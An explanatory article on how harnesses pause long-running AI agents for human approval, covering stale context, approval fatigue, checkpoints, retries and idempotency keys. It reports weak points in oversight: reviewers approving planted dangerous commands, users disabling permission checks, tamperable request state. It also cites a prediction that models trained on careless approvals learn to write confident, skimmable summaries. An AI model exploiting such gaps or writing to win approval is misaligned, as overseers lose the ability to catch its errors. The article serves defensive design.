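# Synchronous and asynchronous human approval for long-running AI agents, and the problem of stale context

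## What are the choices when an agent needs a person's approval?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads text, requests an action such as running a command or searching the web, reads the result and continues. A run is one continuous job, from the instruction to the end, including any pauses, and it can last for hours. Most of a run needs no human attention, but the agent's owner will want a person to review some actions before they happen, such as sending a payment or altering a live database. That person may be in a meeting, asleep or away until Monday.

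Approval can be synchronous or asynchronous. Under synchronous approval, the agent stops all work until the person answers. Under asynchronous approval, it holds only the action that needs approval and continues with other work. In both cases, things can change during the wait. For example, a colleague might edit a file, or a password might expire. Text the agent has read that was true when written but is now false is called stale context. An agent that acts on it can do damage even with a person's approval.

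### One tool call, from proposal to execution

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot run anything itself. The text it takes in at each step is its context, which consists of its instructions, the earlier messages, the results of its tool calls and its own plan. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that executes its tool calls, stores its text and enforces permissions. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines the term more strictly, requiring four parts: an agent loop, a tool interface, management of what enters and leaves the context, and control mechanisms such as limits and verification.

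*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a simple example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness assembles a context from the tool descriptions, the permission rules, the current folder and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model outputs a structured request to run a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, adds the request and its output to the end of the context, and sends the whole context back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

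The harness only adds to the end of the context, except during compaction, when it replaces older context with a shorter summary to make room. Otherwise, the old context is an exact prefix of the new one, which lets OpenAI reuse earlier computation and keeps costs down. So the README stays in the context as it was when the model read it. Codex appends a notice when its own settings change, such as the working folder, but a loop of this kind does not by itself detect a colleague's edit to the file, so the model has to read the file again to see the change.

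Before executing an action the model has requested, the harness can check whether the action is allowed. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a permission model that sorts actions into those the harness allows automatically, those that require approval and those it prohibits. Actions that require approval stop at an approval gate, where the harness will not execute them until a person, the approver, has decided on them.

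OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes how an agent waits for approval. If the model calls a tool to cancel order 123, the harness records an interruption and returns it to the developer's application, together with the state of the run. The application asks a person to decide, marks the request approved or rejected, and resumes the same run from that state. The harness executes the cancellation only then, and only if the person approved it. After a refusal, the model can read the approver's reason and try something else.

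The simplest trigger for an approval gate is a fixed rule about a tool. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds requests that the agent makes when the user's intent is unclear, and reviews that supervising software starts when it detects unusual behaviour or rising cost. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists irreversible operations, sensitive data and low confidence as typical triggers.

### What products ask people to approve

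The best overview of current practice is *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), which covers 21 production agent systems, 59 academic papers and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Fifteen of the 21 systems ask for approval while the agent runs, mostly for small actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks about individual shell commands, and ChatGPT asks about individual calls to outside services. Some requests are larger. Devin, another coding agent, submits a whole plan for approval and later the finished code change. Codex and Google's Gemini CLI also ask for wider permissions, for example to act outside the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent may work freely.

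The simplest products accept only yes or no. More often, a third button makes the approval last for the session or permanently, and Wang and colleagues point out that each click expands what the agent may do without asking. LangChain, a framework for building agents, lets the approver edit the action before it runs. Devin accepts comments on its plans. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude, the approver can also block the action and suggest another, or abandon it and send the agent a completely new instruction.

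Approval requests often contain little information. Many products show the raw command. ChatGPT and the general-purpose agent Manus show little more than a question asking whether to allow it, which Wang and colleagues say leaves users "essentially guessing". This is a problem even for someone who has been watching the agent all along, and it is worse for someone who opens the request two days later and has to judge whether one line of code still makes sense.

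Wang and colleagues compare the products on six dimensions: what needs approval, how finely the product divides it, what triggers the request, which answers are possible, how the product limits fatigue and how much information it shows. None of these covers how long the agent waits for an answer or what it does in the meantime. This may be because the wait barely matters in their leading example, where a developer asks Claude Code to refactor a login module and sits at the keyboard through dozens of prompts, one for each file write or command.

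New Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode from August 14, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In this mode, a classifier, a model that judges whether each tool call is acceptable, replaces the routine approval prompts. It blocks anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. But the harness applies any rules that explicitly tell it to ask before it uses the classifier, so those calls still go to a person, as Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains. The remaining requests are therefore more likely to be ones somebody singled out in advance, and a change to a live database is an obvious candidate for such a rule.

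### A request at 17:00 on Friday

Suppose a company has asked an agent to carry out a migration, a reorganisation of part of its customer database. By Friday afternoon the agent has read the layout of the tables, written the migration script and planned to run it in the weekend's maintenance window, a few hours on Saturday night when hardly anyone uses the system. The harness holds an access token, a temporary credential that opens the database, but a person must approve any migration at this company.

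An agent requests approval at 17:00 on Friday, just after the approver has left. The approver grants it at 09:00 on Monday, 64 hours later. By then, a colleague has changed one of the tables, the maintenance window has passed and the token has expired.

The simplest design, synchronous approval with a live process, keeps the program running while it waits for the person's answer. In Anthropic's software kit, the harness calls a function that the developer has supplied, and execution stops until that function returns. According to Anthropic, the call "can stay pending indefinitely". This design suits an approver who answers within minutes. Over a weekend, it keeps an idle process running, and a crash can lose the pending request.

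For longer waits, the harness can save a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state from which it can restart the run, and then the process exits. Anthropic recommends this when a person might take longer than the process can reasonably stay up, and OpenAI likewise tells developers to store the state and resume from it when the decision arrives. A restarted run may repeat an action it has already executed, which is harmless only if the action is idempotent, meaning that doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to 10 dollars is idempotent, but raising it by 10 dollars is not, because each repeat raises the price again. Whether the migration's run is saved or its process stays live, nothing happens for 64 hours, and then the harness tries to run Friday's script.

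Asynchronous approval lets an agent keep working while it waits for a person's decision. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a commercial work-order system in which 20 of the 85 tools require approval. When the agent calls one of them, the harness stores a snapshot of the call and its parameters, sends the request to the approver and immediately returns an identifier for the pending approval to the agent. The agent can then take up other tasks, tell the user about the delay or plan an alternative. When the person decides, the harness resumes the stored action and passes the outcome to the agent, which can use it in its next round of planning.

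The immediate reply also has a technical purpose. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) explains that common interfaces to language models require a response to every tool call before the conversation can continue. The harness it describes therefore sends an interim response to indicate that the work is still under way and the result will follow. It was built for slow tools, but a slow approver causes the same problem.

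In the Friday case, the agent might spend the weekend on documentation unrelated to the migration, or it might rewrite the company's application to fit the new tables. The rewriting is speculative work because it assumes the person will approve the migration, and it would be wasted if they said no on Monday.

The remaining design is review after the act, in which the harness executes the action without waiting and a person examines it later. *Externalization in LLM Agents* lists this as one of three common patterns of oversight, along with approval beforehand and escalation when a risk signal appears. The migration would run on Saturday night, within its planned window, but the approver could no longer veto it. If the script deleted a column that the billing department needs, the damage would remain until Monday, and undoing it would depend on a good backup.

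### What "asynchronous" means

The word "asynchronous" is confusing because in one sense it also fits the saved run, where the harness stores the state, the process exits, and the run resumes after the person answers. No process sits blocked, so the machine is free for other jobs, but the agent still does no work all weekend while it waits for the answer.

Even a careful description can make an approval system sound both synchronous and asynchronous. Pan and Hou write that their system suspends the agent's "execution chain" and also that approval does not block its "execution thread". These statements are compatible because only the steps that depend on the request stop, but a reader who sees just the first will think the design is synchronous. An approval is synchronous if the harness doesn't call the model again for that run between the request and the answer, regardless of what happens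 to the process.

### The gap between decision and action

If the agent stops, it loses 64 hours in which it could have finished everything that did not depend on the migration. If it keeps working, some of the new work may depend on an answer that nobody has given, and by Monday Friday's plan will be far back in a much longer context.

Neither choice ensures that the migration is still right to run. An action's preconditions are the facts that must hold when it executes for it to be right. The migration had three: the tables have the layout that the agent read, the maintenance window is open, and the token is valid. All of them held, or were on course to hold, when the agent asked for approval, but none holds on Monday. The expired token is the least dangerous of these changes, because the database will refuse the connection and the harness will get an error. But if the harness then fetches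 a new token, the script may well run without an error, during business hours and against a table it was not written for.

Pan and Hou's system saves a snapshot of the request exactly as the approver saw it. This ensures that there is "no parameter drift", so the agent can't run a different action from the one the person approved. The snapshot doesn't help here, though, because it fixes only the action, and the database kept changing.

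*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls the gap structural because approval, changes in the case and execution happen at different times, and a check made only at the moment of approval keeps no record against which to compare the later situation. The problem can arise even when everyone does their job properly. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give a simple example. A team may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. An agent asks to spend 1 more, and the request goes to a person. While it is pending, another agent spends 1 credit, also within the limit. The person then approves the first request, which was within the limit when the agent made it. If the system acts on that approval without checking again, the team will have spent 11 credits. Peng and Wu call this a stale approval. Two agents can produce the same overspend with no person involved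 if the system checks both requests before either payment goes through, but the second payment then has to fall within a brief interval. A request that waits for a person over a weekend leaves far more time for another payment to use up the limit.

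## How long do agents wait for people, and how well do people decide?

Waits for a person add up even when each is much shorter than a weekend. Anthropic has measured these waits among its own staff, who use Claude agents for work from coding to sales. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) conclude from those records, in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, that human attention is now the bottleneck for what agents produce. In interactive sessions, where an employee works with an agent directly, the agent spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the study.

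### What the 80% measures

Accounts of the study differ on what the 80% is a share of. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, a Fortune article (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), gives it as a share of elapsed session time, but the description attached to the article's web page gives it as a share of delays. On the second reading, if delays took up half of each session and people caused 80% of that delay time, agents would wait for people for 40% of the session.

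The figure is more likely a share of session time than a share of delays. Dominguez (2026) also reads it that way in *The Agent Workforce Kit*. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, an essay on the study, notes that the agents spent more time waiting for people than working, which would not follow if the figure were a share of delays.

Agents also wait for people for many reasons other than approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used Claude to sort 500,000 completed Claude Code turns by why Claude Code had stopped. In 35% of cases it stopped so the user could choose between approaches, in 12% because it lacked a password or other access, and in only 11% to get approval or confirmation before acting. These figures cover stops that the model initiated, so permission prompts from the harness are probably additional. Approval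 therefore accounts for an unknown part of the 80%.

Another problem is that a session's clock keeps running after people go home. If an agent works for two hours, asks a question at 17:00 and gets an answer at 09:00 the next morning, it has waited for 16 of 18 hours, or 89% of the time, even though nobody was slow to reply. A modest number of such sessions could account for much of the 80% idle share. Wilmers and colleagues exclude any wait of more than 30 minutes when they count agents' working hours, according to PyTorchKR. If they calculated the idle share the same way, it consists of many short waits and includes no nights. Otherwise, it could consist mostly of overnight waits, which leave far more time for the context to go stale.

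Dominguez reports that by August 2026, the agents that employees ran in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. In research teams, the ratio was 19 to 1. Employee hours are the headcount multiplied by 40 hours a week. Agent hours include the time the model spends generating text and the time its tools take to run, plus the hours of any subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts. Ten subagents that work in parallel for an hour therefore add ten hours, though the employee may have only one session to answer. The ratio measures how much work agents do per person, but it is a poor guide to how many requests each person faces.

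### Does it matter if agents are idle?

Hochstein objects that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It might not. Suppose each agent works for 10 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of one person's attention. With two agents, the person is always busy and handles six requests an hour, while each agent works half the time. With five agents, each agent works for only 10 minutes out of every 50, so it is idle 80% of the time. The person still handles six requests an hour, so the same amount of work gets done.

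The three extra agents in this example waste very little, since a waiting model does no computation, but they make each request older by the time the person reads it. With two agents, the person turns to a request as soon as it arrives, while with five, the request waits for 30 minutes first. A company that starts more agents because it worries about idle ones will therefore get older requests, and no extra output once its people are fully occupied.

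Removing the human approver would not keep a model busy, because some of its waiting has nothing to do with people. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed Claude Code agents overnight as they built 11 features of a phone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours. Another agent approved their plans, so they did not wait for a person at that step. The model was still working only 26% of the time, because it had to wait for things like builds and tests. Wilmers and colleagues count such tool time as work, so their figure is not comparable with this one.

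A better sign of pressure on people is how much agents write. Wilmers and colleagues estimate how long an employee would need to read all of it, assuming 0.75 words per token (a word fragment, the unit in which a model writes) and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports that a week's output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, and 43 in finance and accounting. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week.

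The estimate overstates the approver's job because nobody needs to read every intermediate step, but it also leaves out the extra time it takes to judge a database command after reading it. An engineer who approves an agent's action will still have read only a small fraction of what led up to it.

### How long agents work before they stop

Agents usually work only briefly before a person hears from them. In the February study, Anthropic measured turns in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. After 45 seconds, people are probably still at the keyboard and aware of what they asked for.

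The longest turns are more relevant to late approvals, because someone whose agent has been working for 45 minutes may well have moved on to something else. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users had doubled and the new users used the product differently. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

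The length of the tasks models can complete has grown much faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task at which a model fails half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In February, Anthropic cited an estimate of nearly 5 hours for its model Claude Opus 4.5. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR puts public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and finds that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months.

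These are hours of human work, and the model may need far less time. The tests also don't include waiting for a colleague's permission. The human hours still matter to an approver, because a request in the middle of a 27-hour task may depend on what would be a day or two of work for a person, which the approver neither did nor watched.

People also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. These figures date from when the product asked for manual approval by default, so they will be higher now that auto mode is the default for many users.

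The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as these users replacing step-by-step approval with active monitoring. That is plausible, but many interruptions have nothing to do with preventing harm. When Claude classified the reasons, 17% of interruptions came from users who found it slow, stuck or excessive. This kind of monitoring also works only while someone is watching, so it doesn't help when the approver left at 17:00 on Friday.

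### How many dangerous requests people catch

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* emphasizes an earlier figure of 93%.

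A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 97% of them. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, someone has to plant a bad request and see whether they reject it.

Anthropic tested how well people review permission prompts by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what looked like a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the tester refused a command that the classifier had allowed.

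The testers also got worse as the session went on, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the clearest measurement of approval fatigue in agents so far. But the testers missed about 83% even early on, before dozens of prompts could have worn them down. Fewer prompts would help with the later decline but would not fix the low starting rate, which could have more to do with how little a reader can learn from a raw command, or how little the testers had at stake.

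The 13.6% figure warrants caution because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, and someone guarding their own company's database might look harder. Anthropic also published the result to justify making auto mode the default. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that neither point seems likely to reverse it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, where a missed command does the most damage.

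People may also disable approval prompts that interrupt them too often. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of this gap must come from taste, since a user can dislike a harmless plan. But it also suggests that people read plans, and that what they are asked about affects how carefully they decide.

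### What the approver has forgotten

The testers saw the dangerous command in the middle of a session they were already following, and most still approved it. An approver who opens a request hours later also has to work out what the agent was trying to do, what it had already tried and why this action came next. For the database migration, that information is somewhere in Friday's context, among everything else the agent read.

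Psychologists use the term situation awareness for a person's perception and understanding of what is going on around them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply it to people who supervise agents. They argue that to decide well at an approval gate, a supervisor must track a plan with many steps, remember earlier actions and know the current state of the run, and that present interfaces do little to help. People who only watch a system lose situation awareness, so they are poorly prepared to step in when it fails. One study they cite found developers so "cognitively distant from the code they must review" that even simple problems were hard to find and fix.

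A delay makes this worse because the approver forgets, and what they do remember may no longer be true. Someone who checked the table layout on Thursday may confidently approve the migration on Monday without knowing that a colleague changed a table on Saturday. Forgetting is arguably safer, because a person who knows they have forgotten can look things up.

Mitchell and colleagues also make the broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: as a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared for the rare case that needs a person. With agents, they argue, people hand over the work that would have taught them to spot mistakes.

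They add that training could reinforce the problem. Developers use human approvals as a signal of quality, but a tired approver accepts whatever reads fluently. A model trained on those approvals could learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next approver even less careful. This could happen without any developer intending it if people approve work without checking it carefully, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that they already do.

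Their evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. The fall from 17% to 5% fits their account of fatigue within a session. For a lasting loss of skill, they rely partly on research into other uses of AI, such as measurements of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a different task from reviewing a migration script. They present the feedback loop through training as a prediction.

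Among the objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, and that following a plan while it unfolds is much harder than judging a page. The February figures on interruptions give the objection some support, since experienced users changed how they supervise, but the figures do not show whether those users caught more mistakes.

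Another objection is that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust a system too much. A further objection is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that human ratings are a poor guide for training if the raters have stopped paying attention.

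### Interrupting people or letting requests queue

The harness can show the approver a request immediately or queue it for later. With an immediate prompt, an approver who is present still knows roughly what the agent is doing, and little has changed since the agent asked. But the prompt interrupts the approver's other work, and the quickest way to get back to it is to click "approve".

A queue lets people review requests when they are alert and see related ones together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batching, where the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes at once. They also suggest that several people share long-running tasks in shifts, and that software checks in advance whatever needs no human judgement. They propose that the interface show the approver a question at important moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" For the migration,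 a good answer would have been that the tables still look as they did on Friday.

The high rejection rate for plans is some evidence that people take more care over larger units of work. It is weaker evidence for queues, because users usually see a plan before the agent starts on it, while the task is fresh in their mind. Anthropic's figures don't compare immediate decisions with decisions on the same requests a day later, so it is uncertain whether the extra care outweighs the lost context.

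Queues also grow longer when approval is asynchronous. An agent that stops for each answer can have only one request open, so the five agents in the example never have more than five open between them. If the agents keep working and each still makes a request every 10 minutes, the person receives 30 requests an hour and can handle 6. After one hour, 24 requests are left over, which is four hours of work. In practice agents would often run out of tasks that don't depend on an answer, which would slow the queue's growth. But a person with 24 requests waiting has much the same reason to approve them without reading carefully as a person seeing the fiftieth prompt of the day.

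Agents are bad at indicating which requests are urgent. Hochstein quotes an engineer at Anthropic who compares them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a cut finger. According to Hochstein, agents can't judge when an interruption is worthwhile because they don't have a good picture of what the engineer is doing or trying to achieve.

If people can't reliably tell which requests are urgent, they have to use a simple order, such as newest first, which leaves old requests waiting, or oldest first, which starts with the requests whose circumstances have had the most time to change. With oldest first, Friday afternoon's migration would be near the top of the list at 09:00 on Monday, and the approver would probably reach it before hearing what colleagues had done over the weekend.

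## How is a run stopped for approval and started again?

The model keeps no state between calls, so a harness that saves the context and the run's progress can stop a run for approval on Friday and restart it on Monday, even on a different machine. Most of the difficulty lies outside the model, in delivering the reviewer's decision to the right run and making sure that no action is carried out twice.

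### One pause, step by step

The Agents SDK is OpenAI's software kit for building agents, and OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to its Python version, describes a pause in detail. For Friday's migration, it would go like this:

1. The model outputs a call to the migration tool, with the script and the database as arguments. The call has its own ID.
2. The harness checks whether the tool needs approval. The developer can require approval every time or supply a function that looks at the arguments. In the guide's example, an email needs approval only if its subject contains the word "refund".
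3. The harness looks for a stored decision on this call. It finds none, so it stops and returns an interruption, which lists the agent, the tool and the arguments.
4. The developer's application converts the stopped run into an object called RunState, writes it to a database as text and notifies the approver. The process can then exit, which frees the machine.
5. On Monday, the application loads the text, rebuilds the RunState and marks the call as approved.
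6. The harness runs the migration, adds the output to the context and calls the model again.

None of these steps adds the time of the approver's answer to the context. Unless the developer adds it, the result comes directly after the model's call, as if the approver had answered at once.

An approval normally covers only the call with that ID, but the approver can also approve a tool for the rest of the run. The JavaScript edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* says the saved state includes these lasting approvals, so a permission someone gave on Friday afternoon still applies on Monday. If several calls are waiting, the approver can decide only some of them, and the harness continues with those and pauses again for the rest.

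### How other frameworks wait

In LangGraph, LangChain's library for building agents, a developer writes the agent as a graph whose steps, called nodes, are ordinary functions. To ask for approval, a node calls the `interrupt` function. As LangChain explains, this raises an exception that stops the node, and a component called the checkpointer saves the graph's state under a thread ID. LangGraph then waits indefinitely. To resume, the application supplies the answer and the same thread ID. A new thread ID would start an empty run.

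Temporal is a system for running programs, called workflows, that have to survive crashes. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* gives the example of a request to delete all test data from a production database. The model proposes an action, and if the action is risky, the workflow waits for a Signal, which is a message sent to a specific workflow by an outside program. The Signal carries the decision and a request ID, and the workflow accepts it only if the ID matches the pending request, so a late answer to an old request can't approve a new one.

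The wait in Temporal's example uses no computing power, and its timer keeps running even if the machine crashes. The default limit is five minutes, after which the workflow ends with a timeout result. With that setting, Friday's request would have expired at 17:05.

Cloudflare, which runs programs for other companies on its network, has a `waitForApproval` function that can pause a workflow for months. The expense-claim example in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* sets a limit of seven days, and the guide shows how to schedule a reminder after 4 hours and escalate to a manager after 24. On that schedule, the migration request would have reached a manager at 17:00 on Saturday, a few hours before the maintenance window. Escalation would have helped this request more than any improvement in how the harness saves the run.

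Some systems keep the run live instead. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework for personal agents. Its PermissionBridge component handles approvals for all agents. When an agent calls a tool that reaches outside its own environment, PermissionBridge pauses the agent and sends the user a Telegram message with buttons to approve or deny the call. Each request has an identifier, so several agents can wait at the same time and each gets its own answer. PermissionBridge handles an agent's questions the same way, returning the user's reply as if it were a tool result.

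The SemaClaw session stays live during the wait, and any user activity extends it. This works well for someone who is chatting with their agent and takes a while to notice the button. It helps less over a weekend when the user is inactive, because nothing extends the session.

### Why held-open connections were a problem

A tool may also need user input in the middle of a call. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a program called a server offers the tools and a client in the harness calls them. Supabase, a database company, wants its tools to request confirmation before they run a query that would delete data, according to the announcement of the protocol's July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

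Google's *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates* explains that before that revision, the server had to keep a connection to the client open so that it could send the question. This works on a laptop but not in a large service, which runs many copies of the server. Caldeira's *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (2026) explains that the half-finished call often sat in the memory of one copy, so the answer had to reach that same copy. While the approver was still reading the question, network equipment might close the connection because it was idle, or a software update might shut that copy down.

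The revision replaced this with multi-round-trip requests. The server now sends its questions and ends the exchange instead of waiting for an answer. The client asks the user, then sends the original call again with the answers attached. The client also returns a piece of text called the request state, which contains whatever the server needs to continue, so any copy of the server can handle the new call.

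Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) gives an example in which a server sends the prompt "Delete 3 files?" along with a request state that encodes a step number and the names of the three files. The client stores this state for the server, so it is in effect a small checkpoint.

This could let a malicious client replace the file names after the user has agreed. The *Multi Round-Trip Requests* part of the Model Context Protocol specification therefore tells servers to treat the request state as if an attacker controlled it. If the state affects what the server may do, the server must be able to detect changes to it, for example with a cryptographic signature. The specification also recommends that the state include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original call.

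Caldeira's demonstration uses a migration that deletes a table of old users. The server signs the name of the database cluster, the name of the script and the time, and it rejects the approval if more than five minutes have passed. In the Friday case, it would reject Monday's approval and the migration would not run. This protection is crude because it limits the age of an approval without checking whether anything has changed.

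It also means that saving the run in the harness is not enough for a long wait. The harness could restore the agent's state perfectly after a weekend, but the tool could still reject the person's answer. The agent would then have to call the tool again, and the person would have to approve the same migration a second time. Cloudflare's guide says that questions from MCP servers typically take minutes to resolve, so a request that may wait for days should be handled by the harness's own approval gate.

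### What a checkpoint can and cannot hold

A checkpoint holds text and data: the context, the pending calls with their arguments, the decisions so far and the position in the program. OpenAI's checkpoint also includes the number of tokens used and the state of any agents that the main agent started as tools. LangGraph can reliably save only values that it can write out as data, not functions or open connections.

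Four things that the run depends on stay outside the checkpoint:

- **The outside world.** The checkpoint contains Friday's copy of the table layout, not the tables themselves.
- **Live credentials.** OpenAI warns developers not to put secrets in the saved state, and by default its kit leaves out the keys it uses for its own logging. A saved token may also have expired, as in the Friday case.
- **Page cursors and other handles.** A page cursor is a marker that a service issues to show how far through a long list a program has read. The checkpoint can save the marker, but the service may have discarded it by Monday. The same applies to the browser IDs that some MCP servers give to agents, since saving the ID does not keep the browser open.
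- **The provider's prompt cache.** This is the earlier computation that the provider reuses from call to call.

Losing the prompt cache affects only cost and speed, because the provider can recompute it from the saved text. The other losses can change what the agent's next action does.

### What it costs to resume

By default, Anthropic keeps a cached context for five minutes after its last use, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. A developer can pay more to keep it for an hour. OpenAI sells 30-minute and 12-hour versions. A wait from 17:00 to 09:00 the next morning outlasts all of them, so the provider has to process the whole context again. For a context of 200,000 tokens, published prices give these costs for the first call after a pause:

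| First call after the pause | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cache still available | $0.04 | $0.20 |
| Cache expired, not stored again | $1.60 | $2.00 |
| Cache expired, stored again for the shorter period | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| Cache expired, stored again for the longer period | $3.20 | $5.00 |

These figures exclude the cost of the model's reply. An agent that continues for many steps will normally store the context again, so resuming with Claude Fable 5.2 costs about $2.00 instead of $0.04. That is 50 times as much, but still trivial for a migration that a company has waited all weekend to run.

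The cost matters more for agents that stop often. If an agent with a context of this size stops 20 times and each answer takes more than five minutes, resuming costs a total of $40 instead of $0.80. A harness could keep the cache alive by resending the context just before each five-minute period ends. Each resend costs $0.04, so this saves money if the answer arrives within about four hours. Over the full 64 hours, resending would cost about $31 to save $1.96.

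Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a charge of $0.08 an hour, on top of the charge for tokens, for agents that run on Anthropic's own servers. The hourly charge stops while an agent waits for someone to confirm a tool call.

### Code that runs again

When LangGraph resumes, it restarts the interrupted node from the beginning instead of continuing from the line where it stopped. Suppose the migration node opens a ticket in the company's change log and then asks for approval. When the run resumes on Monday, the node opens a second ticket before it reaches the approval. In a forum thread titled *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer complains that avoiding this means moving the earlier work into its own node. LangChain's documentation recommends separating such actions or placing them after the approval. Strands Agents, another framework, also reruns the interrupted code when the answer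 arrives.

A restart can also attach an answer to the wrong question, because LangGraph matches answers to questions within a node by their order. Suppose a node checks for a recent backup, asks whether to make one if there is none, and then asks whether to run a migration. The approver says yes to the backup on Friday and no to the migration on Monday. If a routine job made a backup over the weekend, the code skips the backup question when the node restarts after Monday's answer. The migration question now comes first and receives the first stored answer, "yes", so the migration runs although the approver refused it. LangChain warns developers never to skip a question conditionally, but the bug is easy to miss in testing because it appears only if the condition changes during the wait.

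Cloudflare avoids repeated actions in its Code Mode, where the model writes a small program that calls several tools. After an approval, Cloudflare runs the program again from the beginning, but returns logged results for calls that had already finished instead of executing them again, so the ticket would appear only once. Reads come from the log too, so a program that read the table layout on Friday would get that same layout on Monday, even if it has since changed. A restarted LangGraph node would read the current one. A developer has to decide which calls should run again, which in general means reads but not writes.

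### Actions that run twice

A crash can make a harness repeat an approved action, even if the harness isn't designed to rerun any code. Suppose the harness sends an approved $500 payment and the bank pays it, but the harness crashes before saving a new checkpoint. After the restart, the latest checkpoint still lists the payment as approved but not executed, so the harness sends it again.

If the harness instead marks the payment as done before sending it, a crash between the two steps would leave a payment on record that the bank never received. The harness cannot solve this alone, since only the bank can confirm whether it paid.

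LangChain advises developers to remove duplicates in the external system. The usual way to do this is with an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended action. The harness creates the key before the first attempt, saves it in the checkpoint and sends it with the payment. The bank stores the key with the outcome. If the harness sends the payment again with the same key, the bank returns the original outcome without processing the payment again.

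The key has to stay the same across restarts. If the code generates a new random key each time it runs, the bank will process a repeated request as a second payment. The tool call's ID is a natural choice because it is saved with the run. The service also has to store keys for longer than the pause. If a LangGraph node sends a request before pausing on Friday and repeats it on Monday, a service that deletes keys after a day will treat the repeat as a new request.

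Many systems, including plain databases, do not accept such keys. The harness can often get the same effect by writing the key to a small table in the same transaction as the change, so the database applies both or neither. Before each attempt, the harness checks whether the key is already there. Some databases cannot include a change to a table's layout in a transaction, so this would not work for every migration.

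An approval with a signature and an expiry time still needs a key to prevent it from being used twice. In Caldeira's demonstration, the signature alone would not stop a client from sending the same approval again within the five minutes before it expires. The MCP specification notes this limitation and makes the server responsible for any action that must happen only once.

### Software that changed during the wait

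A company may update its agent while an approval request is pending, and the new software may not be able to read the old checkpoint. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with each saved run so that the application can resume it with matching code. Its JavaScript guide also suggests installing two versions of the SDK side by side.

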